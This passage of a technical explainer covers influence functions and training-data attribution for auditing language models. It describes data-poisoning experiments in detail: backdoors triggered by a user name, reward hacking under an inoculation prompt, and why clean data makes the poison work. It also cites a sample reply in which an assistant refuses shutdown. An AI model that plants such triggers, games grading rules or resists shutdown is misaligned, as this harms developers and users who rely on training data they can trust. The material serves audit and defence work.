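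The threshold can also depend on how closely a test question resembles the harmful data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) mixed insecure code with helpful chat conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the model was instructed to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the data, and some were still misaligned with 5%.

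In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead. When harmful examples look different from the good ones, a model can apparently learn to misbehave only in contexts that resemble the harmful examples. This is similar to a backdoor, except that the trigger is an ordinary feature of the data that nobody had to insert deliberately.

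Later training on good data can also hide misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code data. An auditor who built a query only from the standard test questions would have found almost no misalignment to trace.

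## Examples that act only together

An influence score estimates the effect of one example with the rest of the dataset unchanged. Redundant examples, such as the ten copies of the beekeeper's conversation, can therefore each look dispensable even though the group is not. An example can also have an effect only in combination with quite different examples, so a developer who tests it alone will see no effect.

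### Redundancy in the regression

In the earlier regression, ten rare examples share a feature, and no other example affects that feature's weight. Suppose all ten have a target of 1, the weight starts at 0, and weight decay again has a hundredth of the curvature of one example's loss. If m of the ten remain, the weight settles at m/(m + 0.01), which is 0.999 when all ten remain.

| Rare examples removed | Weight afterward | Actual drop | Drop predicted by adding up influence scores |
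|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9989 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.9980 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 0.9901 | 0.0089 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |

The influence function is about right for one example. For all ten, the summed scores are too small by a factor of 1,000.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give the exact change for a regression with one weight:

drop in weight = (sum of feature × residual over the removed examples) / (sum of feature² over the remaining examples)

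Weight decay adds 0.01 to the denominator here, and each example has a residual of about 0.001. Removing one example gives 0.001/9.01, or about 0.0001, while removing ten gives 0.01/0.01, or about 1. Most of this increase comes from the denominator falling from 9.01 to 0.01. The influence function does not capture this drop because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, which keeps the denominator at 10.01.

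Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that removing all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy. The ten rare examples have leverages just under 1/10, so the ratio is about 9,000. Ten copies of one of the 99,990 common examples have leverages of 0.00001, so the ratio is barely above the 10 that addition would predict. Adding up scores therefore works when many other examples share the group's features, but fails when the group is the only source of a feature, as the poisoned examples behind a backdoor are.

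### Scoring and searching for groups

Group influence is the change in a model's behavior when a set of examples is removed from its training data. The standard estimate is the sum of the members' influence scores, and it can work well on real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, with most groups made up of similar examples, and retrained a simple classifier without each group. The summed scores usually underestimated the actual effect, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. In another dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they grouped the examples by the crowdworker who wrote them and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to compare data suppliers.

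But each of the constructed groups made up at least 0.25% of its dataset, whereas 50 poisoned examples in 100,000 make up 0.05%. Koh and colleagues also found that the estimate falls furthest below the actual effect when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. On some artificial data they constructed, the summed scores ranked groups poorly, and on some the predicted effect had the wrong sign. All their models were logistic regressions, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

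An auditor usually doesn't know the group in advance. Konrad and Kuschnig estimate that checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Sets of 11 would take about four and a half years. Hu and colleagues prove that the shortcut of taking the examples with the highest individual scores can fail, even in linear regression with exact scores. Two similar examples may form the most influential pair although neither ranks near the top. Removing the two top-ranked examples may also have less effect than removing only one of them, because their effects partly cancel.

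Removing one example at a time and rescoring the rest after each step handles some of these cases, but it depends on a good first choice. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three. With redundant examples, the procedure would also have to continue through deletions that change almost nothing, as nine of the ten do in the table above. Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm finds the most influential set exactly and quickly, but it relies on the ratio formula for a single regression weight, and neural networks have no such formula.

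### Adding a term for pairs

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction to the summed scores. Summing assumes that the query loss changes in a straight line as removing examples shifts the parameters. Their version also includes the curvature of the query loss:

estimated group effect = sum of single scores + ½ × sum over all pairs (i, j) of (shift from *i*) · (query curvature) · (shift from *j*)

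The term for a pair is generally positive when the two examples shift the model in similar directions with respect to the query, and negative when they shift it in opposite directions. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues show that two similar inputs with the same label tend to be redundant, while two similar inputs with different labels complement each other.

Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and small model. For each, they built 50 groups of up to 400 examples on which the model gave similar outputs, then retrained without each group. The corrected estimate ranked the groups more accurately than summed scores did in all six cases, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67. An earlier method, from *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), instead refines the estimated shift in the parameters. It had improved predictions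 for logistic regression on handwritten digits but was unstable in Heo and colleagues' tests.

The correction adds very little computation. A pool of 270,000 fine-tuning examples contains about 36 billion pairs, but the shifts can be added together, so the method only has to compare each candidate with a running total for the examples selected so far. Heo and colleagues used it to choose 5% of such a pool for training Llama-3.1-8B. The work took 31 GPU-hours, the same as with summed scores. Nearly all of that time went into preparing the model and computing gradients, and the selection step took about four minutes of GPU time per task.

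Models trained on the selected data averaged 66.9 points on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for a selection by summed scores. On school mathematics problems the three figures were 52.7, 46.8 and 19.4, although two methods that simply looked for similar text scored about 58. Summed scores probably did so badly because the top-ranked examples repeated each other. These results show that the correction picks a more useful set of examples to add, but Heo and colleagues checked its predictions against actual retraining only for the small models.

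The correction would not fix the estimate for the ten rare examples. For a query input with the rare feature and a target of 1, removing all ten raises the loss from almost zero to 0.5. Summed scores predict a rise of 0.000001, and the pair term increases that only to 0.0000015, because the method still starts from a parameter shift that is a thousand times too small. Hu and colleagues show that better estimates of the shift form a series, with each term capturing more of the overlap among the removed examples. Here, two terms would double the estimated shift, but reaching even half the true shift would take about 700.

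### Poison that needs clean data

Sometimes even a whole group of poisoned examples has no effect unless other data is present. The clearest case involves subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait by training on a teacher model's output, even though the output has no apparent connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes becomes enthusiastic about cats too.

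In an experiment that Clarke and colleagues reported in November 2026, this happened only after they added harmless data. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even when the prompt included the name Michael.

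Next they added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of the prompts containing "Michael" and on none of the others. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Behavior counted when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
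|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, labeled 7 | Classifies other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names came directly from an 1838 book, so subliminal learning can't explain that result. The 600 poisoned examples paired the name Michael with bird names that have since fallen out of use, and the 20,000 clean ones paired other users with bird names from the same book that are still current. The percentages are probably too high, because the language model that graded the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that the grader had counted as 19th-century in similar runs with the smaller model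 Gemma-3-4b-it, and found that only 55.5% showed a consistent persona.

The third experiment concerns reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a grading rule while ignoring its purpose. In one poisoned example, the user promises to grade keyword density, and the answer defines a term with a bare list of keywords. Each poisoned example also had an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behavior. Developers use such prompts hoping that the model will misbehave only when it receives the instruction. Under that prompt, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and a model trained on 970 poisoned examples did so 6.7% of the time. When Clarke and colleagues replaced 776 of the poisoned examples with ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, leaving 194, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt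 stayed at about 4.5%.

For the image classifier, the researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. They tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had appeared in training only unpatched and correctly labeled. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 made the patch about six times as effective. Adding the same number of correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced its effect to 6.2%, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data.

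### Training length, triggers and the kind of clean data

A larger dataset also means more training steps, and the extra steps alone might have produced the German answers. To test this, Clarke and colleagues trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture required, and got no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time. In the reward-hacking and digit experiments, every run had the same number of steps, so extra steps can't explain those results.

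The trigger was essential. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, the rate fell to zero in all nine versions of the German experiment they tested this way, including versions where it had exceeded 90%.

The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers eliminated the German responses. Replacing half of them reduced the rate of German responses from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. For the bird names, the most effective clean data gave the modern names of the same birds that appeared in the poisoned examples. Resemblance mattered less for reward hacking, where using a common set of general instructions as the clean data still produced a rate of 9.7%.

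Like the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, this one needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists produced some German answers and 400 produced none. The minimum seems to depend on how many poisoned examples each batch contains. Training with 500 poisoned lists in smaller batches, which seldom contained a poisoned example, produced no German answers despite many more training steps. The rate of German answers also fell when enough clean lists were added that the average batch held fewer than one poisoned example.

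These experiments used artificial data and, apart from the digit classifier, only two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to this method. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma-3-4b-it's weights, it also learned to answer Michael in German, which is evidence against that explanation. In six of the nine runs, however, it later stopped doing so.

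### A regression with a task and a trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. Every poisoned example the student trains on contains both a task, such as continuing a number sequence, and the trigger, so these examples don't show whether the behavior goes with the task or the trigger.

Suppose the task is a feature of size 5 and the trigger, a single name, is a feature of size 1. The target is 1 if the behavior is present and 0 if it is absent. To fit a poisoned example, the weights must satisfy

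5 × task weight + 1 × trigger weight = 1

Many pairs of weights do so, and a slight penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 5/26 (0.19) for the task and 1/26 (0.04) for the trigger. The task accounts for nearly all of the prediction because it is the larger feature, so a small weight on it has a large effect. An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so its prediction is only 0.04, and the backdoor seems not to exist.

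A clean example has the task without the trigger or the behavior, which adds a second equation:

5 × task weight = 0

Now the task weight must be 0 and the trigger weight must be 1. The prediction for Michael's everyday question rises from 0.04 to 1, although the poisoned example has not changed.

With many examples and a stronger penalty, the share of the behavior that the model attaches to the trigger is

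1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, none of which show the behavior. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which gives these values:

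| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share attached to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 of the same kind | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 of the same kind | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated | 0.03 |
| 400 | 100,000 of the same kind | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | none | 0.03 |

The researchers chose these constants for illustration, and the shares are not predicted rates of German answers. But the pattern resembles the experimental results. The formula also implies that an intermediate mixture works best in a dataset of fixed size. With 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers was zero when all or none were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A repeat with 30% poisoned gave only 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

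Measurements inside two of the students also fit the explanation. Clarke and colleagues compared how training had changed each student's internal activity with the change caused by an explicit instruction to answer in German. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift toward German was 7 to 14% as large as the one caused by the instruction, whatever name the prompt contained. In a student trained on the mixture, it was about 82% as large for Michael and 4% for other names.

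Other results don't fit the formula. Without any clean data, 100,000 poisoned examples made Gemma-3-4b-it answer Michael in German 76% of the time, taking the best point in each run, although according to the formula poisoned examples alone should never be enough. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the misalignment rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists but only 26% with 150,000 of each, although more examples of both kinds should strengthen the backdoor. The formula also doesn't explain why the German backdoor appeared with an Adam-type optimizer but not with plain gradient descent.

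Some poisoned data also works without clean data to contrast with it. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice alone, it became misaligned. Adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts containing the trigger.

### Testing and filtering part of a dataset

A developer who receives 5,000 number lists from a contractor might fine-tune a model on them alone, see nothing wrong and add them to a larger dataset. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the data behind the backdoor would have passed this test. The developer would have found the problem by comparing a model trained on the full mixture with one trained on everything except the contractor's lists, provided they tested prompts containing the name Michael.

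Leaving out one supplier at a time can also fail, because suppliers' data can be redundant. Suppose two contractors each provide 2,500 of the poisoned lists and a third provides the 100,000 clean ones. Each contractor's data looks harmless when the developer tests it alone. Leaving out either of the first two would probably make little difference, since Clarke and colleagues measured a rate of 70% with only 1,500 poisoned lists. But leaving out the third contractor's data would eliminate the German answers, so the developer would suspect the supplier whose data was clean. To find the cause, the developer would have to leave out the first two contractors together, and with 20 suppliers there are 190 pairs to try.

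Influence scores from a model trained on the full mixture may do better. In Clarke and colleagues' regression, with 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the influence function gives each poisoned example about 400 times the score of a clean one when the query is the trigger's effect, so a ranking would put the poisoned examples first. But the scores poorly predict what deletion would do. The clean examples' scores add up to 0.009, whereas removing all of those examples would lower the trigger's effect by 0.73. This calculation also assumes that the auditor already knows the trigger.

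Filtering by content would not catch the number lists, because nothing in them is German or harmful. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify an example's source, such as a template or a tag naming the model that wrote it, before mixing data from several sources. A model could not then use those features as triggers. They have not tested this, and it would not help when the trigger is a meaningful part of the prompt, such as an inoculation prompt.

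## Computing influence scores for large models, and what it costs

To rank a fine-tuning set by influence, an auditor needs the gradient of the query, the gradient of every training example and the inverse of the curvature matrix. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that matrix would have about 10²¹ entries. No computer could store it, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Retraining would avoid the need for this matrix, but Feldman and Zhang had to train thousands of models even for image classifiers.

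An auditor needs only the product of the inverse and the query's gradient. Grosse and colleagues compute this product once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Koh and Liang had found the product by repeated multiplication. With single numbers in place of the matrix and the gradient, their method calculates v/h without dividing. It starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + (1 − αh)r, where α is a small constant. r settles at v/(αh), and multiplying by α gives v/h. If αh is 0.001, each step closes 0.1% of the remaining gap, so coming within 1% of the answer takes about 4,600 steps. In a language model, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

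### Ignoring the curvature

The cheapest remedy is to leave the curvature out. A training step on example *i* moves the parameters by −learning rate × gᵢ, so it lowers the loss on the query by about

learning rate × g_q · gᵢ

TracIn, a 2020 method, adds up this quantity over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An auditor who has only the finished model can use a single dot product. Reddy and colleagues note that developers also use gradient similarity to select fine-tuning data, choosing examples whose gradients resemble those of a small target set.

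If a rare example and a common one in the earlier regression had equal residuals, and each were scored against a query that shares its feature, gradient similarity would give them the same score. But removing the rare example has about 10,000 times the effect.

### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

Most of a language model's parameters are in layers that multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights to produce a list of outputs. Each weight connects one input to one output. For a single token, its gradient is

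gradient for the weight = input × gradient for the output

The curvature for a pair of weights is the average product of their gradients, calculated on tokens drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the actual next tokens. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, simplifies this in two ways:

1. It sets the curvature between weights in different layers to zero.
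2. Within a layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the output gradients. The average of the whole product then becomes the average product of the two inputs times the average product of the two output gradients.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights and 280 trillion pairs of weights. K-FAC needs only a table of input pairs and a table of output pairs, which together have 34 million entries. Inverting these two tables gives the inverse for the whole layer.

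The assumption of independence introduces errors, and EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) removes some of them. Each small table has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which its quantities are uncorrelated. Pairing every input direction with every output direction gives as many directions as the layer has weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each of them as a product of two numbers, whereas EK-FAC measures it directly as the average squared gradient. Multiplying a query's gradient by the inverse curvature then takes three steps:

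1. Express the gradient in terms of these directions.
2. Divide each component by the curvature along its direction plus the damping.
3. Convert the result back to the original parameters.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work on influence functions. EK-FAC was about as accurate as repeated multiplication and orders of magnitude faster, but they measured accuracy against the local adjustment described earlier, not against retraining. They scored only pretraining data and left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

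One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was from a science-fiction story in which a ship's lonely computer parts from its crew. A search for similar wording would probably have missed this passage.

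EK-FAC makes the curvature practical to compute but still requires a gradient for every training example. Computing these gradients for an entire pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and an auditor who doesn't save them has to repeat the work for each new set of queries. Grosse and colleagues tried scoring only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with a query, but this misses influential examples that share the query's meaning but not its wording. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, which let them score training examples against all those queries in one pass through the data.

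### Storing compressed gradients

Training gradients don't depend on the query, so an auditor could compute them once and save them. But a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per number, and reading it from disk takes longer than recomputing it. The stored version therefore has to be much smaller.

TRAK, a method from 2023, replaces each gradient with a short list of randomly weighted sums of its entries. Dot products between these lists approximate those between the full gradients because the random errors mostly cancel out. The curvature matrix also becomes small enough to invert. But for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 sums, storing the random weights would take 128 TB.

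*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about 1 GB with a method called LoGra. Like K-FAC, LoGra uses the fact that a layer's gradient is built from two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and its output gradients. It shortens each list separately and then multiplies the short lists together, so it never forms the full gradient.

"What is Your Data Worth to GPT?" compares LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of web text. Scoring 256 queries with EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on an Nvidia A100, because the training gradients don't fit on disk and have to be recomputed for each batch of queries. At the speeds measured for LoGra, building a 3.5 TB store of compressed gradients would take about 59 hours, and scoring the queries would take less than two. At the paper's price of $4 an hour for an A100, EK-FAC would cost about $45,000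 and LoGra about $240.

*LoRIF*, the method used in the small audit of Olmo 3 mentioned at the start, compresses further by storing each layer's projected gradient as two lists whose product approximates it. In their version, Reddy and colleagues store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which adds several corrections to projected gradients. One divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer already estimates during training. Another reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". The most important is the rescaling of gradients to equal length described earlier. Without it, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages, because long texts tend to have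 large gradients. In a search of 365 million passages, the top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 1.5% of factual queries without rescaling and 39% with it.

### Comparing scores with retraining

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. *LoRIF* calculates it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing half the examples.
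2. Train five models on each subset and average their losses on the query.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results.

An LDS of 1 means that the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. The test requires 500 training runs here, so *LoRIF* applies it only to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. These are the results with about 233,000 training examples:

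| Method | LDS | Storage | Time to score the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 0.01 | 0.4 GB | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 617 GB | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGra, smaller store | 0.21 | 154 GB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, smaller store | 0.21 | 18 GB | 26 seconds |
| LoGra, larger store | 0.31 | 617 GB | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF, larger store | 0.34 | 549 GB | 4.8 minutes |
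| EK-FAC, no stored gradients | 0.39 | 2 GB | 20 hours |

Curvature makes a large difference in this test but made little in Paulo and colleagues' experiments on bad advice, so its value seems to depend on the data and the query. Even EK-FAC's score of 0.39 is far from a perfect ranking, presumably in part because of chance differences between training runs, which no method could predict.

### Sampling instead of inverting

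Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the curvature table altogether. They start from the trained model and repeatedly nudge its parameters, combining ordinary training steps with random noise and a pull back toward the starting point. After each nudge, they record the loss on every training example and every query. If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together, training on the example should help with the query. The score is

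Bayesian influence = −covariance(loss on example *i*, loss on the query)

The sign is negative because the score describes giving the example more weight, which lowers the query's loss when the two losses move together.

The regression shows how this replaces the inverse curvature. Noise barely moves the common weight, because 99,990 examples constrain it. Only ten examples constrain the rare weight, so it moves much more, and the losses on a rare example and a matching query vary together more strongly. For a bowl-shaped loss, the covariance reduces to the ordinary influence function when the noise is small. The method also works on any type of layer, whereas EK-FAC works only on certain types.

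Its accuracy depends on how well the random steps explore the parameters near the trained model. On small image classifiers, Kreer and colleagues got about the same LDS with their method as with EK-FAC, but EK-FAC was around five times faster. On a language model with 14 million parameters, their method was less accurate, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

In a speed test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models, because EK-FAC has to fit the curvature before it can score anything. That advantage would disappear in a large audit. The test used 2,000 nudges, and each nudge requires running the model on every example. A million examples would therefore take 2 billion runs, compared with a million gradient computations to build a store.

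### One bit per coordinate

A compressed store has to keep the information that future queries will need, but it is built before anyone knows what those queries will be. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) work out which numbers are best to keep.

They first divide every training and query gradient by the square root of the curvature plus damping, so that the influence score becomes a dot product between the two adjusted gradients. They prove that, for a store with a fixed number of coordinates, keeping the leading principal components of the adjusted training gradients minimizes the worst-case error over all queries of a limited size, averaged over the training examples. These components are the directions in which the adjusted training gradients are largest on average.

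Finding principal components among billions of parameters is impractical, so their method approximates them separately for each table of weights, of which the 32-billion-parameter model has 448:

1. **EK-FAC projection.** Keep the 262,144 EK-FAC directions with the highest curvature and divide each component by the square root of its curvature plus damping.
2. **Principal components.** Using about 10,000 sample conversations, find the 2,048 combinations of those directions along which the adjusted gradients are largest. This step accounts for correlations between directions that EK-FAC ignores.
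3. **One bit per coordinate.** Store only the sign of each of the 2,048 numbers, plus their average size.

For example, the four coordinates 0.9, −1.1, 1.3 and −0.7 have an average size of 1, so the store records them as 1, −1, 1 and −1. The query's coordinates keep their full precision. If they are 0.5, −1, 0.2 and 0.4, the exact dot product is 1.53 and the stored version gives 1.3.

A coordinate normally takes 16 bits, so storing only its sign leaves room for about 16 times as many coordinates. For this method, the extra coordinates help more than the lost precision hurts. On GPT-2, scores from one-bit and 16-bit storage had correlations of 0.89 to 0.92. Storing only signs ruined some versions of LoGra, with one correlation falling to −0.36. Heo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the curvature makes the coordinates more equal in size, so discarding their sizes does less damage.

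In tests against retraining on GPT-2, where a full gradient takes up 162 MB, the method had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC. In a second test, GPT-2 was retrained without the 50 to 300 training examples that each method ranked as most influential on a set of test passages. Removing the examples chosen by this method raised the model's perplexity on those passages more than removing those chosen by the other compression methods. This test is closer to an audit than LDS because it depends on the top of the ranking.

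### At scale, the reference is EK-FAC

Heo and colleagues then tested the chat versions of OLMo 2, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Retraining these models on many subsets would have taken too much compute, so they measured how closely each compressed ranking matched the ranking from uncompressed EK-FAC. They compared the whole ranking and the top 20, using 100 queries and 1,000 fine-tuning examples. With less than 16 KB per example, their method was competitive with other methods that used over 100 times as much storage. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement was still improving at the largest storage size they tried.

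These results show how well compression preserves EK-FAC's scores, not how well the scores predict retraining. If EK-FAC misranks an example, a compressed version that misranks it in the same way counts as a success. Heo and colleagues use their GPT-2 results to defend measuring agreement with EK-FAC in place of LDS. Across 28 combinations of method and storage size, LDS had a correlation of 0.95 with agreement on EK-FAC's top 20 and 0.84 with agreement on its whole ranking. This is reasonable evidence that agreement with EK-FAC tracks LDS for GPT-2, but the largest OLMo 2 model has about 250 times as many parameters.

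Their method might also have an unfair advantage in matching EK-FAC because it uses EK-FAC's curvature. To check, they gave the same curvature to two competing methods, which still matched EK-FAC less well than theirs did.

The small number of candidates is a bigger concern for auditing. The top 20 of 1,000 examples is the top 2%, whereas 50 poisoned examples in a million are 0.005%. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK finds sentences that state a given fact, where a score of 1 means that such a sentence always ranked first and 0.5 means that it always ranked second. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. The smaller test alone would not have revealed this failure. The researchers attribute most of it to how TRAK calculates gradients and to its lack of rescaling, problems that other methods avoid.

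### An audit budget for a million examples

The timings from Heo and colleagues give a rough budget for auditing a million fine-tuning examples on the 32-billion-parameter model, using one B200, a recent Nvidia GPU:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing and compressing the gradients, at 0.247 seconds each | 69 GPU-hours |
| Storing them, at 115.6 KB each | 116 GB |
| Storing them uncompressed, at 62.4 GB each | 62 petabytes (62 million GB) |
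| Finding the principal components | 18 minutes |
| Storing the principal components | 481 GB |

The principal components take up four times as much space as the million examples they compress. Their size doesn't depend on the number of examples, so they make up a smaller share of the storage for a larger dataset. Keeping 256 coordinates per table of weights instead of 2,048 would shrink them to about 60 GB. Heo and colleagues process the examples in batches of about 11,000, and each batch needs about 2.6 TB of temporary disk space to store 262,144 first-stage coordinates per table for every example.

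The budget excludes the time needed to fit the curvature, which they don't report. They fit it on only 10,000 conversations, 1% of a million, but EK-FAC must also find the eigenvectors of every small matrix, which takes work that grows with the cube of a layer's width. During fitting, it stores at least three numbers per weight, or about 190 GB for this model at two bytes per number.

Running queries also takes time. Comparing 100 queries with 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds, starting from query gradients that had already gone through the first stage. Most of that time probably went into loading the 481 GB of principal components, so comparing against a million examples should not take a thousand times as long. Scoring a million examples for one query requires about 0.9 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds once it has read the stored examples.

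The timings are for documents of about 500 tokens, and the long worked solutions in a reasoning dataset would take longer. A preference pair contains two responses, so it would presumably take about twice as long as a demonstration. The stored gradients also apply to only one version of a model, so the auditor has to recompute them if the developer changes the data and fine-tunes again.

Runs on complete fine-tuning sets suggest that the 69-hour figure is realistic. *LoRIF* reports processing the roughly 2.2 million demonstrations for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B in 68 to 72 hours on one H200, an earlier Nvidia GPU. For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples took 180 to 200 hours on two H200s, or about 0.35 GPU-seconds per example. Both runs truncated the examples, though, to 1,024 tokens for Olmo and 512 for Apertus. Once the Olmo store was built, scoring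 all 2.2 million examples for 1,000 queries took between 36 seconds and 8 minutes, depending on the store's size.

Choe and colleagues estimate that computing a gradient for every example takes about as much compute as one pass of training over the same data. A developer with enough compute to fine-tune a model therefore usually has enough to build a gradient store for it.

The same arithmetic suggests that a large developer could also check the scores against retraining. An LDS test with 100 subsets would take 100 fine-tuning runs on half a million examples each. If training takes as much compute per example as building the store, the 100 runs would take about 3,400 GPU-hours for each pass through the data. Few academic groups could use that much compute, but it is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models.

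### Pretraining corpora

Searching pretraining data is a much larger problem. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a corpus of 160 billion tokens and used TrackStar to search the whole corpus without prefiltering. They stored 65,536 numbers for each of the 365 million passages, which took up 87 TB. Accuracy was still rising as they stored more numbers per passage, but they had run out of memory.

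Applying the speed and storage of the one-bit method on the 32-billion-parameter model to datasets of different sizes shows the difference in scale:

| Data | Pieces of 500 tokens | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning set above | 1 million | 69 | 0.12 TB |
| Chang and colleagues' corpus | 320 million | 22,000 | 37 TB |
| Olmo 3's pretraining data, 5.9 trillion tokens | 11.8 billion | 810,000 | 1,400 TB |

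Retraining the model to test the scores would have taken too much compute, so Chang and colleagues used what they call a tail-patch test. They gave the finished model one more training step on a passage that TrackStar had ranked highly, then measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The average increase was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for passages found by keyword search. The test measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect when the model first trained on it.

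Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact in question, putting one in the top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with 52%. When the model correctly completed a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", TrackStar's top result was a biography of a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Some top results of an influence search are therefore likely to have no obvious connection to the query, and a few really are irrelevant.

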